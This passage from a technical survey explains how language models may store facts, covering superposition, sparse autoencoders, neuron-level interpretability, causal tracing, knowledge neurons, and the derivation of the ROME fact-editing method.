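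### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when features end up sharing dimensions. The input is a list of invented features. Each is zero with a set probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to rebuild it:

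$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with $h$ and adding a constant from $b$. ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represents depends on sparsity. If the features are nearly always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

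In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and all other pairs have a cosine of -0.81. The table gives each feature's dot product with $h$ when the active features have the value 1 and all directions have length 1.

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | -0.81 | -0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | -0.50 | -1.62 | -0.50 |
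| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | -0.50 | -0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes the negative scores, and adding a constant of -0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The same correction works when two neighbours are active. When features 1 and 3 are active, however, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the two that are present. A better decoder wouldn't help, because feature 2 on its own at a strength of 0.62 produces the same vector. But at 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on only about 8 per cent of inputs, so the network gains more from representing all five than it loses from such mistakes.

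Without ReLU, the network would never represent more features than it has dimensions. The loss of such a linear network is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ its direction. The first sum shrinks when the network represents another feature, and the second grows when directions overlap. In the linear case, the overlap always costs at least as much as the extra feature is worth. ReLU makes negative overlaps free as long as only one feature is active, which is why opposite pairs appear first. Elhage and colleagues found abrupt transitions between dropping a feature, overlapping it with others and giving it a dimension of its own. They also cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

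### Why a few active features can be recovered

A larger example shows how the noise depends on the number of active features. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Suppose it represented 73,728 features, or 32 per dimension, in random directions, and that every active feature had a strength of 1. The dot product of the stream with a feature's direction would then be 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, plus noise of about $\sqrt{k/2304}$, where $k$ is the number of active features. If all the features were active, the noise would be 5.7 times as large as the signal. If 40 were active, it would be 0.13 times as large. The highest dot product among the inactive features would then be about 0.62 and the lowest among the active ones about 0.64, so a threshold could barely separate them.

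Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, does better by solving for all the features together. Among all the combinations of features that add up to the observed vector, the standard method picks the one with the smallest total strength. If the directions are random and $k$ of $n$ features are active, it recovers the right ones when the number of dimensions $d$ satisfies roughly

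$$d \ge 2k \ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

For the residual stream in the example, this allows about 190 active features instead of 40. The number of features that could be active matters much less, because the limit depends on it only logarithmically.

The condition fails when many features are active at once. With 1,000 of the 73,728 features active, it would require about 8,600 dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that rare features suit superposition better than frequent ones, which may need directions that overlap less with others.

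Correlated features are harder to recover too. If two of them nearly always occur together, almost any split of their joint vector into two parts fits the data equally well. The condition also assumes that the decoder already has the *dictionary*, the list of all feature directions. Nobody has this list for a language model, so researchers must estimate the directions from the same activations they want to decode.

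### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a dictionary from examples. It works much like the clean-up memory in Plate's scheme, but it returns several items at once and has to learn its own list of items. A researcher first runs a language model on a large amount of text and records the vector $x$ at one layer for every token. The autoencoder's encoder then gives each entry in its dictionary a score, and a function $f$ sets most of the scores to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by that entry's direction and adds up the results:

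$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are called latents, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are their directions. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activating many latents or activating them strongly. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the highest scores. Afterwards, people or another language model look at the texts that activate a latent and describe what those texts have in common.

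Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature the model uses, but the training objective only rewards accurate reconstructions that use few latents. A dictionary with the wrong features can achieve this in several ways.

In *feature splitting*, one feature becomes several narrower latents when the dictionary is large enough. The two keys in the example of a memory with two facts had a cosine of 0.6. A single latent for "famous building", pointing midway between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, would reproduce 80 per cent of the squared length of either vector. Two latents would reproduce all of it, with only one active at a time. A large dictionary therefore favours the split, and the number of features a researcher finds depends partly on the dictionary's size.

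In *feature absorption*, a latent for a general feature stays off for some examples because a more specific latent already includes that feature. Suppose the model represents the Eiffel Tower as the sum of two perpendicular features of strength 1, "landmark" and "Eiffel Tower". An autoencoder with one latent for each would incur a penalty of 2. If the Eiffel Tower latent instead pointed along the sum and the landmark latent stayed off, the reconstruction would be equally exact and the penalty would be only 1.41. The latent described as "landmark" would then fire for other landmarks but not for the Eiffel Tower, so an experimenter who switched it off to remove the idea of landmarks would miss the Eiffel Tower.

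Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many features autoencoders recover when the true features are known. They used 3,200 random directions as the features and generated 100-dimensional vectors from them, with 20 features active on average. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents each. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the vectors. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 43 per cent.

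This is a severe test, since by the rule from compressed sensing, 20 active features would need about 200 dimensions even with a known dictionary. Yet when all features were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9 per cent of the directions, so the examples contained enough information to succeed. The other methods still failed on them, and one, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. The first fixed the latents' directions at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder's weights. The third trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The best scores from the partly random versions were close to those of the fully trained autoencoders.

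| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Latents that match their descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one attribute by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with the cosine limit is less random than it sounds, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough for a direction that started perpendicular to a feature to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, so some of these autoencoders may have learned a blurred form of the true features. Even so, high scores on these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the right dictionary. In the first row, even the fully trained autoencoder left 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and a rarely mentioned fact could lie entirely in that part.

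Autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers trained on latents with ordinary probes trained directly on the activations, across 113 datasets. The comparison included cases that should favour autoencoders, such as those with very few examples or wrong labels. The latents won on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. An ordinary probe is usually the better choice for someone who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it. An autoencoder is still useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to label.

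### The method in 2026

Researchers are still working on better autoencoders, but the tests used to compare them are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard set of tests and found that two of them can give an autoencoder lower scores the longer it trains. In a comparison of four similar designs, only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the designs from random variation between training runs. The most reliable test of quality used the same 113 datasets. In that test, on one widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a classifier given only one latent was 76 per cent accurate, and one given five was 80 per cent accurate. So a single latent often carries a good part of a concept, but seldom all of it.

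The noise also affects the comparison with random baselines. In a standard test of recognising concepts, Chanin estimates that a gap between two single runs must exceed 0.035 to be reliable when the classifier sees one latent, and 0.012 when it sees five. The gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found is therefore large enough to be reliable if the classifier saw five latents, but not if it saw one.

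Anthropic, which develops Claude, did much of the early work on these methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has turned from the long-term goal of breaking a whole network into understandable parts to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change to urgent needs such as investigating misbehaviour, so it is not a judgement on the dictionary approach.

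### Are the neurons already readable?

Autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and superposition offered an explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata had helped find one of the original examples, in which an image network called InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. On a second look, no later part of the network used that combination of neurons. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were when the architecture was changed to help deep layers learn, while the network's size and training data stayed the same.

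For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as one job.

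A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements from a newer mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the model's expert blocks on each run raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but some combined unrelated roles. One neuron for Colorado, for example, occasionally responded to tornadoes.

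In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still serve several purposes, because its fixed column of the down-projection can add the same concept in many unrelated situations. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

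Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to decide which concept a column stands for. The J-lens averages over many positions in text to estimate how a vector in a middle layer affects the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of these positions contribute very noisy estimates. A vector that looks like one concept may therefore partly reflect the J-lens itself.

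### How shared units can be sparse

These results are compatible with distributed storage if we consider concepts and facts separately. The neuron for "John" comes close to storing a concept locally, because it has one recognisable effect. But it is shared between facts, because facts about the tool and the Gospel both use it. Each fact also uses many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. The combination of neurons can be specific to the fact even though no single neuron is.

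Kanerva's sparse distributed memory has the same structure, but an item in Kanerva's example uses a thousandth of the locations, whereas a language model uses a far larger share of its neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number of neurons rose from 14,000 to 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was 12 per cent with the always-on block included and all neurons ranked together.

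A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs. About 200 of its roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for almost all of the effect, as small a set as autoencoder latents could provide. This count is not directly comparable with inneratom-ai's. Arora and colleagues held the remaining neurons at their average activity and measured one contrast, such as "is" against "are", whereas inneratom-ai switched the remaining neurons off and required the whole prediction to stay nearly as good.

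Neither count measures how many neurons store a fact. Average loss is also a poor test of whether a model has kept rare facts, because common words dominate it. Discarding the weakest activations could remove a minor poet's birthplace without noticeably changing the average.

Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons, because the residual stream has much more need to compress. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, each of the 26 layers has 9,216 hidden neurons, and together these neurons write about 240,000 different vectors into a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so most of the vectors have to overlap. The hidden neurons have more room, and their nonlinear response favors aligning features with single neurons, whereas the residual stream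 has no such preferred axes. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

A measurement by Arora and colleagues fits this division. They needed about 100 times as many units for the same behaviour when they described MLP blocks by the components of their output instead of by their hidden neurons. In a holographic memory, a single component carries almost no information about any one item. That prediction therefore fits hidden neurons poorly, since many of them can be read one at a time, but it fits the components of the residual stream better. The hidden layer looks more like a sparse distributed memory, although a much larger share of its units is in use.

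### From a feature to an edit

Suppose a researcher has found a good direction $f$ for "Paris" in the residual stream at layer $l$. The dot product $f \cdot h^{(l)}$ measures how strongly the model represents Paris at that point, and adding a multiple of $f$ to the stream while the model runs steers the model. Single neurons can be used in a similar way, because each has a fixed output vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, but the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

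Steering with a direction may have effects that its name doesn't suggest. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. These vectors were optimised to behave this way, and ordinary features may not, but the experiments show that an editor has to test a direction at the strength and in the combination in which it will be used.

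Even a direction that works perfectly leaves the weights as they were. The readout at layer $l$ is a sum over everything that earlier blocks added:

$$f \cdot h^{(l)} = f \cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(f \cdot a^{(i)} + f \cdot m^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector, and each MLP contribution $m^{(i)}$ is a sum over thousands of neurons. Many different sets of weights could produce the same total, so the direction does not determine which weights produced it.

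The "Paris" direction $f$ is also too broad for editing a single fact about the Eiffel Tower. The Louvre and Notre-Dame also lead to "Paris", so subtracting $f$ whenever it appears would change the answer for all three. An edit that adds $u\,k^\top$ to a down-projection needs an output vector $u$ and a key $k$ that picks out the Eiffel Tower. The "Paris" feature can help with finding $u$, but the editor still has to find $k$ and choose which matrix to change.

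## Finding where a fact is stored

Someone who wants to change a model's output so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome has to choose which of the model's many weight matrices to edit. *Locate-then-edit methods* first identify the layer or weights that seem to hold the fact, then edit the weights there. The two best-known ways to locate a fact are causal tracing, which compares layers, and knowledge attribution, which scores individual neurons.

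### Causal tracing on one prompt

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, while the experimenter records the vectors at every token and layer.

In the second run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The noise obscures which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

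The third run starts with the same noise, but at one token and layer the experimenter replaces the noisy vector with the clean one from the first run. The later layers then continue from there. If this raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the clean vector would have undone about half of the damage:

$$\frac{0.47 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.51$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of which vectors matter most.

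Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLP blocks had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring late-layer vectors at the prompt's last token also raised the probability, and attention had the larger effect there. This is less surprising, since the model's output is computed from that position.

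Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP blocks were needed by restoring a clean vector at the subject's last token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Clean vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention made no such difference. So the model's answer depends on what the middle MLP blocks do to the subject's vector.

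Tracing cannot identify which of those blocks is responsible. Each block adds so little that restoring its output alone has hardly any effect. Experimenters therefore restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in the Space Needle example. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons instead. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each hidden neuron $j$, with normal activation $\bar a_j$, they calculated the score

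$$\text{Attr}(j) = \bar a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_j)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

where $P$ is the probability of "Dublin" as a function of that neuron's activation. The integral follows the neuron from zero up to its normal activation and adds up the changes in probability along the way. If nothing else in the input changes, the score equals the probability of "Dublin" with the neuron on, minus the probability with it off. In practice, Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

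They repeated this for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them. This left an average of 4.13 *knowledge neurons* per fact. Switching these off reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

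Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average number of neurons lay between two and five, so the small number is not itself a finding. They also scored neurons one at a time, which suits local storage better than distributed storage. In Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, each of an item's thousand or so locations would score close to zero, even though together they hold the whole item.

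Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular determiners "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared for every pair of plural determiner and noun they tested. By the method's own measures, grammar was as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to predict "scattered", a word that often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one.

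Yet switching off the neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2 per cent of sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammar experiment does not establish this, because a block could store both, but it does show that the method finds influential neurons for any regular pattern in the output. Finding such neurons for a fact is therefore weak evidence that they store it.

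### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers and edited each of the nine with ROME. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact.

The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was -0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Edits averaged 99 per cent success at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last.

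Success rates this high left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the difference between layers must come from the last one, where ROME fails because of its design. ROME makes its change at the subject's last token, and after the last MLP block no attention remains to carry that change to the end of the prompt. So the 94.7 per cent mainly reflects whether an edit could affect the answer at all.

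The result does not depend only on this ceiling, however. Hase and colleagues also found it in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they judged edits by their effects on rewordings and neighbouring facts. They then tried three other editing methods and four other tasks:

- making the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy;
- making the right answer less likely;
- making the right answer more likely;
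- making the model give the right answer even when the subject is noisy.

Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 points, although much of the variance remained. It helped most in the last task, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing added about 3 points in that task, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing identified.

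### Tracing in newer models

The broad pattern that Meng and colleagues found has held up in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which write from left to right, and in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words in any order. In all four, the early-to-middle MLP blocks mattered most at the subject's last token. Switching off MLP blocks identified the same region. The effect was weaker and more spread out in LLaDA and Dream, even for facts that both types of model answered with equal confidence.

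Park and Jo also edited facts in batches of 500, varying the token and layer they edited. In LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the subject's last token and much less well at tokens after the subject. The best layers overlapped with those identified by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying out edits. Because they compared averages over many facts, their results don't show whether tracing a single fact in these models reveals where to edit it.

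Tracing can also locate the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for such experiments, tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's city in layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only three prompts, and if several layers have similar effects, a small change can alter which layer has the largest effect.

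The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". A model that processes text from left to right computes the same vectors for those words in both prompts, because the vectors don't depend on later words. Its weights must therefore retrieve the same information there. The four-layer difference must come from the noise or from how the model later uses that information, not from where the weights store it.

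*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) draws a similar distinction between looking up a fact and extracting the answer from what the lookup returned. Tracing the output may pick out components that do the extraction, so the study trained probes on the activations at different layers to find where an athlete's sport first becomes readable, and used the result to choose which MLP layers to edit. The hypothesis was that edits to the lookup would be harder to bypass.

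### One fact, different neurons

If a few neurons store a fact, an attribution method should find the same neurons for different wordings of a question about it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for at least one. They called the fact inconsistent if this share fell below a threshold.

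Three attribution methods all classed the same 77 per cent of facts in LLaMA3-8B as inconsistent, compared with 42 per cent in GPT-2 and 55 per cent in LLaMA2-7B. These percentages depend on the threshold, and a different way of setting it gave 70 per cent for LLaMA3-8B. Even for the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, on average less than a fifth of a fact's neurons were identified for more than one wording.

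Errors in the attribution methods could produce low overlap too, so Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero. The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large increase means the model was damaged more generally.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Increase in perplexity (per cent) |
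|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Consistent | Those for all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18 |
| Inconsistent | Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105 |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons the methods found for one wording affected that wording but hardly any of the others. Erasing the neurons found for every wording affected the other wordings too, but damaged unrelated answers much more.

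Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons are associated with the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones respond. When they suppressed strong attention scores, activations fell in the neurons for that question but barely changed in other neurons. Sparse distributed memory would predict something similar, because it treats each wording as a slightly different address that activates a partly different set of locations.

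The position at which neurons are measured may also affect how much the results differ between wordings. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where the vector depends on the whole question. Results from the subject's last token might differ less, at least in models that process text from left to right.

### Planting a memory and looking for it

None of these experiments can confirm that a location is correct, because nobody knows where a trained model stores a fact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they picked a random 1 or 0.1 per cent of the hidden neurons and trained only those neurons' columns of the down-projection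 until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether five localization methods could find those neurons.

All five methods did far better than chance. The best, called Hard Concrete, learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still produces the sentence. When the sentence was stored in 0.1 per cent of the neurons and the method could select 0.5 per cent, it found more than 80 per cent of the right ones in three of the four models. But it selected five times as many neurons as there were to find, so at least four in five of them were wrong.

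Every method found a larger share of the neurons storing a sentence when the sentence was stored in 0.1 per cent of the network's neurons than when it was stored in 1 per cent, although random guessing did ten times worse in the smaller set. This supports the prediction from sparse distributed memory that items stored in smaller sets of units are easier to localise. But Chang and colleagues forced the sentences into small sets of neurons, and ordinary training may not do so.

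Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used planted data to test which weights a change to a model affects. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5 per cent of the weights eligible for the experiment. The researchers then tried three methods of making the models forget the people in three of the groups.

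To score each method, Boglioni and colleagues ranked the weights by how the method had changed them, then calculated how often a randomly chosen weight that held the data ranked above a randomly chosen one that did not. A score of 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a method given the locations of the data-holding weights in advance scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses in the model's answers almost as well as that method did.

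The chosen weights are hard to locate because they are scattered at random through the matrices. AlphaEdit, one of the three methods, is a relative of ROME that adds outer products to a matrix. This changes nearly every weight in the matrix, so AlphaEdit could not pick out scattered weights even in the right layer. The study also took AlphaEdit's layers from earlier work instead of running causal tracing, so the result is weak evidence about whether tracing would have found the right layers.

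In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that finding and changing specific parameters effectively removes knowledge. The assumption did not hold in their controlled experiments.

### Memorised passages

A memorised passage should be easier to find than a fact, because a fact can appear in many wordings and the passage has only one. Chang and colleagues collected passages that models could reproduce almost word for word, including poems, addresses and web links. For each passage, they switched off the neurons that a given method had identified and measured how many words the model still got right, both in that passage and in the other memorised ones. The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with 0.5 per cent of the neurons switched off in nearly every layer. Integrated gradients is the method that Dai and colleagues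 used to find knowledge neurons.

| Method | Loss of accuracy on the passage (percentage points) | Loss on other passages (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Highest activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods that erased the most of a passage also did the most damage to other passages, often related ones. In GPT-2 XL, for instance, erasing one address made the model worse at recalling other addresses. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

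They also compared switching off neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL with switching off the same number in a single layer. Switching them off across many layers erased much more of the passage. Only one layer, near the input, had nearly as large an effect on its own, and switching off neurons there also damaged all the other passages. A passage therefore seems to depend on many layers.

Some of the text that a model can reproduce may not be stored as a separate item that can be located. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained image-recognition networks on the attention weights of three Pythia models to distinguish kinds of memorised text. It found that a model can guess a substantial share of its extractable passages from its general knowledge of language. The study located the relevant parts of attention only indirectly, through the networks it trained, and did not check them by switching those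 parts off.

### Writable places and storage places

Tracing may have failed to predict where edits succeed because an edit can work in a layer that never stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others have added.

If they are right, edits should work wherever the change can still affect the model's answer. This fits the successful edits throughout GPT-J and the failure at the last layer. The LACUNA results fit too, since SimNPO changed the answers without singling out the weights that held them. A more direct test would be to plant a fact in one layer, check whether tracing finds it, and compare edits there with edits elsewhere.

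But an edit can override an answer even if the fact is stored locally. If a single neuron in layer 5 stored only the Eiffel Tower's city, an edit to layer 12 could still cancel that neuron's output. The lack of correlation between tracing and editing therefore doesn't show whether storage is local or distributed. Local storage could also explain the results of Chen and colleagues if the model kept a separate copy of the fact for each wording.

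The memorised passages are harder to explain that way. In GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete had to switch off about 1,500 neurons to lower accuracy on a passage by 57 points. It is good at finding planted neurons, so it probably didn't miss a few neurons that held the whole passage. Someone who favours local storage could still suppose that each passage has many private copies, and that the damage to related passages comes from neurons the method selected by mistake.

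Tracing most reliably identifies the MLP blocks in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token. This narrows down the layers, but leaves millions of weights that may hold many other facts. An MLP block uses the same weights at every token, so knowing the token doesn't narrow down the weights any further. At the last token, the model has read the whole name and can form a key for the Eiffel Tower. Tracing is therefore more useful for choosing the key than for choosing the exact layer, and ROME takes its key from the hidden neurons' responses at that token.

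## Changing one fact

ROME, the best-known locate-then-edit method, adds a single outer product to the down-projection matrix of one MLP block. The same kind of update overwrites an association in a correlation matrix memory, except that ROME first whitens the key so that the edit disturbs other associations as little as possible.

### Deriving the ROME edit

Meng and colleagues treat the down-projection $W$ as a memory that returns values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ for keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$, which are the hidden neurons' responses. They assume that training has already found the matrix with the smallest total squared error over these pairs. The edited matrix $\hat W$ must return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ exactly, and otherwise keep the error as small as possible:

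$$\min_{\hat W}\ \sum_i \lVert \hat W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

If $W$ was optimal, any change to it adds exactly $\sum_i \lVert(\hat W - W)k_i\rVert^2$ to the error. ROME therefore picks the edit with the smallest sum of squared collateral changes. Solving the problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for the constraint gives $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, where $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

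$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the new value and the value the matrix currently returns for $k_*$. A plain overwrite would multiply this difference by $k_*^\top$. ROME instead multiplies it by $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, where applying $C^{-1}$ is the whitening step.

Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces. To get $k_*$ for the Eiffel Tower, they put 50 random snippets of text in front of the name, one at a time, and average the hidden neurons' responses at the name's last token. To get $v_*$, they use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when substituted for the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as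 a tower. The weights change only after the search, when the formula updates them in one step.

### How far the edit spills over

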